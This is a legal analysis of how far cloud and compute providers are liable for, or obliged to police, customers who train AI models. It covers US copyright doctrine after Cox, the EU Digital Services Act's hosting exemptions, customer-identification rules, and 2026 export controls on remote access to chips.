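Suppose a startup rents GPUs and trains a model on pirated books. The provider is probably not liable for contributory infringement, because GPUs have many lawful uses and it did not encourage the piracy. If the provider advertised its service as a safe place to train on pirated books, that would be inducement.

A publisher could write to the provider, name the startup and ask the provider to stop the training. Under a literal reading of *Cox*, the provider could ignore the letter without being liable, since even specific knowledge of infringement is not intent. But a federal court in California let a photographer sue Twitter for allegedly ignoring more than 100 notices about his pictures. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the court distinguished the case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.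 That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's rule, because ignoring a letter neither encourages infringement nor makes a service useless for anything but infringement. Still, a cautious provider would respond to such letters.

Providers take more risk when they supply special tools with their machines. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* (2026), authors sued over scripts in Nvidia's software for building language models. The scripts allegedly downloaded a dataset of about 196,640 pirated books and prepared it for training. Nvidia argued that the software as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the scripts separately. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the claim survived on both theories, inducement and tailoring, though the authors still have to prove their allegations.

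### A cluster built for one developer

Microsoft designed a supercomputer for OpenAI to train its models, and publishers have tried to hold Microsoft liable for what OpenAI did with it. After *Cox*, the New York Times tried to add a claim that Microsoft had built the system "exclusively for OpenAI" and had designed it to give the newspaper's articles disproportionate weight, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). On August 6, Judge Sidney Stein refused to allow the new claim because it came too late, according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). He did not decide whether a custom cluster can be "tailored" to infringement.

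A group of authors kept a similar claim against Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) responded in September that it had tailored the supercomputer to *training*, which is not always infringement, since OpenAI could have used the same machines to train on licensed books or on books whose copyright had expired. In October the authors still argued that Microsoft was liable for OpenAI's copying, and that it had also infringed directly by giving OpenAI copies of their books (PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)).

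Microsoft has the better argument about the machines, because the Supreme Court's test depends on whether a service has substantial lawful uses, not on how many customers it has. The Court did not limit its two-part rule to public services, although the authors could point out that it described Cox as serving "the general public", which a custom cluster does not do. The claim about handing over books is more promising. It concerns Microsoft's own alleged conduct, so the authors would not have to prove that Microsoft intended OpenAI to infringe.

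*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, so plaintiffs may rely more on that theory. Ochoa says most courts treat the ability to terminate access as enough control, and cloud companies have that ability. Profit is harder to prove, because a provider usually charges the same rent whether the training data is pirated or licensed. A provider that also owns part of the AI developer might gain if pirated books made the model more valuable, but a plaintiff would have to show this profit was direct enough.

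The result of Cotropia and Gibson's test depends on what makes the training illegal. If it is illegal because the data is pirated, a provider may have to open the customer's files to check, and stopping the machines could also interrupt lawful work. But if a law required a license for training runs above a certain size, billing records could help the provider identify a suspicious customer, and it might be able to stop the run before it finished. Courts would then have less reason to treat the provider like Cox.

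### Negligence claims

*Cox* interprets federal copyright law, and other areas of law have their own rules. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision on trademark law, a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa notes that the Court rejected almost the same rule for copyright in *Cox*.

A negligence claim differs because it concerns the company's own carelessness. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend may have to compensate a pedestrian the friend hits, even if the lender intended no harm. If a cloud company ignored a credible warning that a customer was training a model to attack hospitals, an attacked hospital could likewise sue without proving that the company intended the attack.

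The hospital might still lose. It would have to persuade a court that the cloud company owed it a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to make companies protect strangers from a customer's crimes. The company would cite *Taamneh* against such a duty. It would also argue that its carelessness was too remote a cause, since the customer had to train the model and someone had to use it in an attack. In many states the claim would be harder still if the hospital lost only money. These questions of duty and causation fall mostly under state law, and the Court did not decide them in *Cox*.

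### What legislators would have to write

Thomas observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it usually does so expressly. Lawmakers who want compute providers to act on what they know should therefore write that duty into a statute. A ban on "aiding and abetting" illegal training would probably not be enough, because courts read substantial requirements into those words, as *Taamneh* shows.

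A notice procedure like the gambling law's would be clearer, as long as the statute also set a penalty for ignoring a notice. Private parties should not be able to send these notices. Cox's notices came from a contractor for the music companies, and Cox had no way to verify them. If anyone could send a binding notice about a training run, an AI company could use one to interrupt a competitor's work.

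A safe harbor that gives immunity to providers that check their customers would have little effect if courts would not hold careless providers liable anyway. Lawmakers would first have to create a duty or liability, so that providers had something to gain by meeting the safe harbor's conditions.

A duty that began only when a provider knew of illegal training would give providers a reason to avoid finding out. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every provider that can support very large training runs to check customers' identities and keep usage records. They should also specify whether victims can sue a provider that neglects these checks, because courts in many states may treat a violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence.

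## Mere conduit and hosting in EU law

The European Union protects internet companies from liability for what their customers transmit or store, whatever kind of law the customer breaks, whereas the US safe harbors in section 512 cover only copyright. The E-Commerce Directive created the EU protections in 2000, and they are now in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Keller and Barata write in *Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the new law overhauled the rules on user content but preserved the directive's key ideas. The act also applies to American cloud companies that serve customers in the EU.

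### The three exemptions

Article 4 covers a "mere conduit", which transmits a customer's information or provides access to a network. A conduit is not liable for what passes through if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. A broadband company that delivers a pirated film meets these conditions. It keeps its protection even if it knows about the piracy and has no policy of disconnecting repeat infringers.

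Article 5 covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, such as a copy of a popular video on a server near its viewers. The company must leave the copy unaltered, keep it up to date, and remove it promptly once it learns that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.

Under article 6, hosting is the storage of information "provided by, and at the request of," a customer. A host is protected from liability unless it actually knows of illegal activity or content and fails to act quickly to remove the material or block access to it. For damages claims, knowing facts that make the illegality apparent also counts, but knowing in a general way that some customers store illegal files does not.

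A host that ignores a valid complaint loses its exemption but does not automatically become liable, because the victim still has to prove a claim under another law. The exemptions also do not bar courts and authorities from ordering a company to stop or prevent an infringement.

### Voluntary checks and general monitoring

Article 7 provides that companies do not lose an exemption solely because they look for illegal content in good faith. The clause is meant to avoid discouraging these searches, and *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* describes it as a response to ambiguity in earlier court decisions. But a host that finds an illegal file now knows about it and must act. Article 7 therefore helps companies that intend to remove what they find, but a company that would rather keep a profitable customer still has a reason not to look.

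Article 8 forbids any general obligation on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still issue specific orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove identical copies of a defamatory post and some posts with an equivalent meaning.

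A national law that made every cloud company search its customers' files for illegal AI training would probably violate article 8. A duty to record how many chips each customer rents is easier to defend, because the provider would be measuring the use of its own machines. A provider could still object that the real purpose was to look for illegal activity. Only the EU could remove the doubt, by writing an exception into a later regulation that respected fundamental rights.

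### The active role test and *McFadden*

The CJEU has limited the hosting exemption to companies that behave neutrally. In *Google France* (2010), which concerned advertisements linked to trademarks, it held that a host's role must be technical, automatic and passive, without knowledge of or control over what it stores. Charging for the service does not make a host active. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the court said eBay would lose the exemption for offers it had helped sellers present or promote.

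The Digital Services Act adopts this test in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law and guide its interpretation. Under the recitals, a search function or personalized recommendations also do not by themselves give a host specific knowledge of illegal content. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof observes that the exemption seems to be widening even though hosts now have sophisticated content moderation systems.

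A provider that rents out one GPU by self-service is plainly neutral. A provider that designs a data center for an AI company is more involved, but the test concerns the customer's information, and choosing chips and cables reveals little about that. Engineers who help prepare the training data could gain both knowledge of it and control over it. Under this test, the American authors' claim that Microsoft gave OpenAI copies of their books would matter more than their claim that Microsoft tailored the machines.

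The CJEU set a different limit for conduits in *McFadden v. Sony Music* (2016). Tobias McFadden, who sold lighting and sound equipment, offered free Wi-Fi without a password, and someone used it to share a Sony recording. The court held that he was a conduit and did not owe Sony damages. It also held that the rule requiring hosts to act once they know of illegal content does not apply to conduits.

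But the CJEU allowed a national court to order McFadden to protect the network with a password and to make users identify themselves before getting the password. It rejected monitoring all the traffic or closing the connection as alternatives. A company can therefore be required to identify its customers even if it isn't liable for their past conduct.

### *Russmedia* and data protection

A newer decision limits the hosting exemption when personal data is involved. Russmedia runs a Romanian website for classified advertisements. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on the site that used a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

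On December 2, 2025, the CJEU ruled that the hosting exemption did not release Russmedia from its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning a party that decides why and how to use the data, even though a user had written the text (CJEU, 2025). Before publishing sensitive data, the site must check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, PwC's *ECJ* explains, the site must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.

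WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls the CJEU's ruling a departure from long-standing case law. The court applied the 2000 directive, but Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes that article 6 of the Digital Services Act now contains the same exemption. The result would probably be the same today, because the Act leaves data protection law unaffected. Woods's *Image rights and false claims* (2025) reports disagreement about how far the ruling applies beyond its facts.

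The Russmedia ruling probably does not extend to ordinary infrastructure as a service (IaaS), because Russmedia published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms let it reuse them. A cloud company that stores a customer's training data on the customer's instructions is normally a "processor", which must keep the data secure but does not have to check that everyone in it has consented. The company's claim to be only a processor would be weaker if it also used the data to train its own models.

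*Russmedia* is still relevant to compute because it concerned the company's own duties under a separate law. Lawmakers could likewise require compute providers to check their customers, and the hosting exemption would not excuse a provider that failed to check.

### Whether rented computing is hosting

The Digital Services Act does not clearly classify infrastructure as a service (IaaS). One recital lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, as do *Who does the DSA apply to?* from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and *Consultation version of DSA Guidelines due diligence obligations for digital services* from the Dutch regulator, ACM. But under another recital, cloud infrastructure can use the liability exemptions only "to the extent that" it qualifies as a conduit, a cache or a host. The classification depends in each case on what the service technically does.

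A third recital says that cloud and web-hosting companies do not count as spreading information to the public merely because a website runs on their "storage and computing services". The drafters evidently knew that cloud companies compute as well as store, yet the definition of hosting mentions only storage. A cluster rented for AI training does several things:

| Part of the cluster | What it does | Closest category |
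|---|---|---|
| Disks | Hold the training data, the code and saved copies of the model | Hosting |
| Outside connection | Brings data in and sends results out | Mere conduit |
| Links between chips | Exchange intermediate results | Doubtful |
| Processors | Run the customer's program | None |

Training data that the customer uploads fits the definition of hosting best. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit less clearly because the customer never uploaded them. But the customer's program calculated them and saved them to disk. A court would probably find that the customer provided the weights, just as someone who types a letter into a web-based word processor has provided the letter.

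The links between chips literally transmit information. But a conduit carries it to a receiver, whereas these links only pass numbers from one step of a calculation to the next. Some switches also add the numbers together on the way, and a conduit is not allowed to change what it carries.

The processors are the hardest part to classify because their purpose is to change information. A provider could argue that they store data, since their memory holds it during the calculation, but then every computation would count as storage and the storage requirement would hardly limit the exemption. In *Legal Analysis of the Intermediary Service Providers of Non-hosting Nature*, a study for the European Commission, Schwemer, Mahler and Styri (2021) warn that the legal position of cloud processing may be uncertain. Schwemer and Mahler (2021), in *Drafting Ideas for the Revision of Non-hosting Liability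 Exemptions in the EU*, also treat temporary processing as a gray area distinct from storage.

In a consultation on the planned law, the cloud trade association CISPE (2020) proposed a separate category of exemption for cloud infrastructure, arguing that providers neither know nor control what customers store. The European Parliament and Council kept the three old categories. CISPE has since argued that lawmakers should not regulate cloud infrastructure like telecoms, describing cloud infrastructure as technology that computes and processes data as well as storing and distributing it. This description is accurate, but it suggests that a category limited to storage does not cover the whole service.

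The French cloud company Cloud Temple goes further and says in *The Digital Services Act* that the specific duties of hosts do not apply to IaaS at all. That is hard to reconcile with the recital that lists cloud computing as hosting. The argument would also hurt IaaS providers if it succeeded, because a company that is not a host cannot use the host's liability exemption for the files on its disks.

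The best reading is that an IaaS provider is a host when it stores files, a conduit when it carries outside traffic, and neither when it runs computations. A court might instead treat the whole cluster as one hosting service. In *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained*, Husovec (2023) argues that when a company cannot separate a regulated activity from the rest of its service, the law regulates both together. His examples are mostly websites, such as Google Maps, which mixes Google's own maps with users' reviews.

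Even if a court followed Husovec, article 6 would protect the provider only from liability "for the information stored". The provider could therefore have a host's duties for the whole cluster but protection for only part of it.

Without an exemption for computation, a provider's liability for it would depend on national law, such as negligence law. A landlord like TeraWulf is even further outside the scheme, because the Digital Services Act covers only services provided electronically and at a distance.

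On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to address a shortage of data centers and dependence on a few non-EU cloud companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Neither aim requires the EU to decide how to classify rented computing, though the classification would matter more if Europe had more data centers.

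### What a host must do

A host has several duties even while it is exempt from liability:

- When a court or authority orders it to act against specific illegal content, it must report what it has done. The power to give the order comes from other laws. The order must state its legal basis and reasons, and the host must normally tell the customer about it.
- When an authority orders it to provide information about a specific customer, it must likewise report what it has done. The order may cover only information that the host already collected to provide its service.
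- It must let anyone report illegal content electronically, and it must decide on each report promptly and without bias.
- If it removes content or suspends a customer because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the customer specific reasons and explain how to challenge the decision.
- If it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a likely future crime, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities.

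Unlike CALEA, the rule on information orders does not require companies to build new capabilities. A European authority could use such an order to ask for a customer's billing records, but not to make the provider install new sensors.

An infrastructure host's duties barely grow with its size. Husovec explains that the most demanding rules, such as assessing risks to society, apply to search engines and to platforms that spread users' content to the public, once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that rents 200,000 chips to its only customer, an AI developer, may publish nothing, so these rules would not apply to it, however powerful the model it helps to train.

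### Illegal images, an attack and a dangerous model

Suppose a photo-sharing site runs on rented servers, and a user uploads images of child sexual abuse. The cloud company is a host, so it is exempt from liability until it knows about the images. A charity then sends it the images' exact web address. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination, as it could here. The cloud company must then act quickly and report the suspected crime.

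CISPE says that a cloud infrastructure company often cannot find or delete a single photograph on a customer's site, so it may have to shut down the whole site, including everyone else's lawful pictures. The recitals partly address this problem. Under them, reports should normally go to the company that can remove the specific item, and a host that cannot remove it should tell the sender. But article 6 makes no exception for such a host. If the site's owner will not delete the photograph, the cloud company's safest choice is to cut off the site.

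Suppose a customer rents a server and uses it to flood a hospital's network with traffic. Storing the attack program on the provider's disk suggests hosting, and sending the traffic over the provider's network suggests mere conduit, but running the program on the provider's processor fits neither category.

The choice between conduit and hosting matters once the hospital calls the provider. A conduit could leave the server running and owe no damages until an authority ordered it to act, whereas a host would lose its exemption from liability if it did not act quickly. Hosting is the better category here because this provider, unlike a broadband company, can switch off the machine sending the traffic. The law's definition of illegal content also covers a program used for an illegal activity. If the attack endangered patients, the provider would also have to report it.

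Under either category, the hospital could argue that it is suing over the computation, not over a stored file or a transmission. No European exemption clearly defeats that argument, so the provider would have to rely on national law, for example by showing that it had not been careless.

The third customer is training a model that could help people make biological weapons, and no law forbids the training. An employee of the customer warns the cloud company. Even if the warning is detailed and correct, the company has no duty as a host to remove anything, because content is illegal only if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state.

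The duty to report crimes might not apply either, because a dangerous capability alone does not suggest that anyone is likely to commit an offense. If the employee also passed on messages in which the customer planned an attack, the company would have to tell the police, but the Digital Services Act would not require it to stop the training.

If the EU later required a license for such training, the model's weights might become illegal content, since the definition includes information that is unlawful because of a related activity. A report about an unlicensed training run could then end the provider's exemption from liability for the stored weights. Blocking access to the weights would not necessarily stop the training, so the licensing law would need to include a power to halt it.

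Until then, the provider could stop the training only under its contract. The Digital Services Act imposes no duty to serve, but it requires a provider to apply its restrictions on customers' content objectively and proportionately. A provider whose contract has a term as broad as Amazon's ban on "otherwise objectionable" content could cite that term against the dangerous model. It would have to tell the customer which facts and term justified the decision, and the customer could challenge that explanation in court.

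## Customer identification and remote-access rules for cloud computing

The US government first wanted cloud companies to identify their customers because of hackers. A hacker abroad can rent an American server, attack an American company from it, and rent another when someone notices. The provider may know nothing about the renter except an email address and a payment method.

In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign cloud customers, and in 2023 President Biden added a reporting requirement for AI training. The department published a proposal but appears never to have finalized it. In November 2026, it adopted a different kind of rule, which restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

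### The order on foreign hackers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it. Providers would have to keep records including each customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to log in.

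These duties concern only foreign customers, whereas the FCC's telephone rules cover all customers. But a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would have to answer some questions too. The provider would also need a way to catch false answers, since someone who enters a Chicago address may be a hacker in Moscow.

The order also let the department use two "special measures", but only after an investigation. The department could make providers refuse or restrict service to a particular foreigner who had repeatedly used American servers for hacking or rented them to hackers. It could also make providers do this to customers throughout a country if a significant number of people there were doing the same, so a lawful business could lose its servers because of what others had done.

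The department asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs US export controls, summarized them in its 2024 proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Commenters generally supported checking customers' identities, but most said the requirements would be a burden. Some asked for freedom to check risky customers more closely than others. A few expected the scheme to fail because hackers know how to get around identity checks.

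### Reports on large training runs

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, extended the scheme to AI. A US provider would have to tell the department whenever a foreigner did business with it to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. The report would have to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

The department was to decide which models were large and capable enough to be covered. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. California's SB 1047 later used the same figures but would have applied to American customers as well.

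Resellers were an obvious way around these duties, because police may not be able to get a customer's name from a foreign reseller that never recorded it. Under the order, an American cloud company had to make its foreign resellers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The American company would pass the reports to the department and would have to stop supplying any reseller that did not provide them.

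The department combined both orders in the proposed rule, published on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. A provider would have to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could allow a foreigner to train such a model, without having to establish that the customer had started training. That wording suits a cloud company, which at least knows how many chips a customer has rented.

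A provider could be excused from asking every foreign customer for identity documents if it showed the department that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. This exemption resembles a safe harbor. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions because they would leave some hackers unidentified. The proposed exemption applied to identity checks, and there is less reason to have one for training reports, because a provider's skill at detecting stolen credit cards gives the government no information about a large AI model.

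The reporting duty would have given the government information but no power to stop the training. The special measures targeted people who used American servers for hacking, so a developer with no such history could still finish its model after being reported.

### Whom to check

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which appeared shortly before Biden's order. They wanted the government to set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude most customers. Providers would investigate customers above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold as AI developed.

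Egan and Heim argued, in part, that renting chips is easier to control than selling them. After a company ships 10,000 chips to a foreign buyer, it cannot easily take them back, and the buyer may use them for years. A cloud company can rent the same buyer 500 chips, watch whether it asks for more, and cut it off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore thought customer checks could allow more precise export controls, while closing the gap that let foreign companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They also expected the reports to warn the government of sudden advances in AI.

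This scheme differs from the 2021 order mainly in how it treats small customers. Hackers need very little computing power, so a rule against hacking has to cover people who rent one cheap server, which means checking an enormous number of accounts, most of them harmless. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, which few customers can afford, so a rule about training can cover far fewer accounts. Renting 5,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $7 million a month, and checking such a customer thoroughly would add almost nothing to the bill.

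The industry commenters who doubted identity checks were probably right about many hackers, because someone who wants one server for a weekend can use a stolen identity and abandon it afterward. It is much harder to sign a contract for thousands of chips under a stolen name. Someone trying to deceive a provider at that scale is more likely to use a genuine company and hide who owns it, which the provider would not discover by copying a director's passport.

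Commenters also warned that the special measures would push foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. A customer with one server could switch in an afternoon and might prefer a provider that doesn't ask who they are. A developer who needs 50,000 chips has fewer alternatives because American companies own so much of the world's cloud infrastructure, though that share would shrink as other countries build large data centers. Privacy is a more general problem, and several commenters wanted the rule to be compatible with the EU's GDPR.

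Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, removing both the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs and the specific duties concerning foreign resellers. Trump's 2021 order appears still to be in force, so the department could finish the part of the rule about identifying customers, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. This remaining part is aimed at hackers, and identity checks are most expensive and easiest to evade when used against them.

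### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls gave the government another way to reach cloud customers, but the Commerce Department's own interpretation had stood in the way for years.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. At first, a Chinese company might have avoided the restrictions by having a foreign subsidiary receive the chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply the chips to any company that is headquartered in China or another listed country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026 that this requirement still applied.

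The test did not cover renting computing power. In January 2009 the bureau issued an opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also took the view that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

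Nvidia would have needed a license to ship 5,000 of its H100 chips to a Chinese AI company's office in Tokyo. But a Japanese data center could buy the same chips and rent all of them to the Chinese company. The company's engineers could then log in from Beijing, with only data crossing the border.

The old position is a sensible reading of the word "export", because nothing controlled leaves the country where the chips are. It makes much less sense if the purpose is to limit what the customer can compute, since a rented chip performs the same calculations as one the customer owns.

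The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, had already made licenses to ship certain chips to China conditional on rigorous customer checks against unauthorized remote access. The November rule uses a similar method on a much larger scale.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the bureau issued it without first asking for comments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the bureau did not write the rule itself, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits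 the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, which the government renamed by executive order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips themselves, without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them from one foreign owner or country to another, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides each license application individually.

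In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts may count as knowing them. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask whom a data center serves, so it has much less reason to stay ignorant than it would under a duty based on actual knowledge. The rule also requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by people in the listed countries.

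The rule reaches cloud companies because export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer". Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese customers, and nobody needs a license. If it agrees two years later to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company, the data center's owner or operator needs a license, even though no chip moves. The rule doesn't formally overturn the old opinions, but in Wiley Rein's view it "materially narrows" them.

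### The threshold in chips

The license requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. If a newer chip had twice the TPP, about 380 would be enough.

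The rule adds up the chips across "linked data centers", because counting them one building at a time would be easy to evade. Data centers are linked if they are connected so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. If the Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, and the operator runs the two sites as one system, the rental counts as 800 under the rule. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve such customers separate from the rest.

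Here is how the threshold would apply to customers of a data center in Japan that uses H100s:

| Customer | Chips rented | Total TPP | License needed under the remote-access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese car maker | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| The same subsidiary | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, half at each of two linked sites | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes |
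| Chinese online shop, only for recommending products | 5,000 | 79 million | No |
| French AI developer | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | No |

With one exception, the rule depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it rents, not on what it computes. The rule would not apply to the French developer even if it were training a model that helps people make biological weapons, while the car maker's subsidiary would need a license even if it used its 800 chips only to simulate crashes.

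The exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social media app displays. The bureau does not think they pose a comparable threat to national security. But they are also AI models trained on the same chips, and a provider cannot tell from billing and hardware data what a model is learning. Unless the provider inspects the customer's work, it may have to rely on the customer's word.

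The threshold is also far below the computing power needed to train a leading AI model. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order. A low threshold is easier to defend because the bureau wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, and a few hundred chips can run one for many users. But a threshold this low also covers a good deal of ordinary business computing.

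TPP measures how fast the rented chips can work, while Biden's figure of 10²⁶ operations measured how much work they had done. A customer that rents 700 chips for a year can perform more than 300 times as many operations as one that rents 800 for a day, but only the second exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. Capacity has a practical advantage because the provider knows it when it signs the contract, before any training starts.

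### Existing customers and enforcement

Data centers that were already renting this much capacity to Chinese companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also reports that the bureau made "contestable" assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements. An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably complain if the government now treated its old contracts as violations.

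The United States cannot easily fine a foreign data center, but it can threaten to cut off the data center's access to future chips. The threat is serious because the most advanced chips depend on US technology. But unlike a phone company that the FCC removes from its database, the data center can keep operating with the machines it already has. An operator with enough chips for the next few years and a Chinese customer willing to pay well might accept the penalty.

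The rule leaves Chinese companies other ways to obtain computing power. The threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, so a company might stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily combine those chips to train one large model, but it could use them to run many copies of a finished one. The rule also appears not to cover data centers in the United States, because a chip that has never left the country has not been exported and the bureau describes the new control as applying to overseas data centers. If so, a Chinese company could still rent American chips in Virginia. The unfinished 2024 rule would at least have required the provider to verify the company's identity.

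Ownership may be the hardest thing to check. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes Megaspeed, which buys Nvidia chips and is under scrutiny by US officials, as a Singapore company, while Johnson describes it as Chinese. An exporter would have to settle that question before shipping anything, perhaps using only company registers and the customer's own statements. Because a headquarters can be little more than an address, the rule's requirement to look into ownership and control matters more than where the customer is headquartered.

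The rule addresses some of this risk by country. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan. A Malaysian data center with no Chinese customers therefore needs a license for its chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. This distinction may reflect average risk fairly well, but it penalizes an honest Malaysian company for where it is based.

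Choosing customers by headquarters has advantages for the government. A provider can investigate a company's ownership without reading its code, which raises fewer privacy problems than searching files for dangerous work. The test is also reasonable if the worry is a rival state's military, but it is a poor test for dangerous AI in general, because a careless or malicious developer can have its headquarters anywhere.

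### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic had to apply an even broader identity rule in June 2026, although it lacked the data to do so. According to HSF Kramer, a law firm, the Commerce Department used its export control powers on June 12 to order the company to bar all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model. The department cited reports that people could override the model's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. The controls also covered Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had given to a small group of organizations.

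Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it turned off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey such an order more selectively.

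Ordinary customer checks would not have solved the problem. A Canadian engineer who lives in Seattle has an American address, an American phone number and probably an American credit card. Blocking foreign IP addresses would have cut off an American on holiday in France but not the engineer. Even a copy of a driver's license would usually not have helped, because most American licenses do not show citizenship.

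An order based on nationality can cut off some employees in an office while their colleagues keep access. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access, alleging significant harm to its business. The November rule avoids this difficulty because it depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of its employees' nationality.

The order is also hard to reconcile with the bureau's old position on hosted software, since Anthropic's customers use the models on its servers rather than downloading them. Anthropic could have argued in court that it was exporting nothing, but it chose to cooperate with the government. HSF Kramer calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

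A cloud company given a similar order would be in much the same position as Anthropic. It could identify every account and disconnect any machine, but with only email addresses and payment details, it could not tell which users were foreign. It would have to cut off lawful customers or risk breaking the law. Phone companies usually gave even bookmakers several days to go to court, and 90 minutes is too short to ask millions of people for their passports. A government that wants to exclude a group of customers at short notice has to make providers collect the relevant facts in advance.

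Those records would spare many people from an overbroad shutdown, but they would also make shutdown orders easier to issue. In June, Americans lost access along with everyone else, which gave the government a reason to resolve the matter quickly. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, few American voters would have noticed, and the controls might have lasted longer than 18 days.

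## How renting computers for AI differs from carrying messages

A training run differs from a telephone call in what the equipment does, how long the job takes, who the customer is and when any harm occurs. Some of these differences weaken the case for copying a telephone carrier's duty, while others make a duty easier to apply to compute than to calls.

### A new product and a delayed harm

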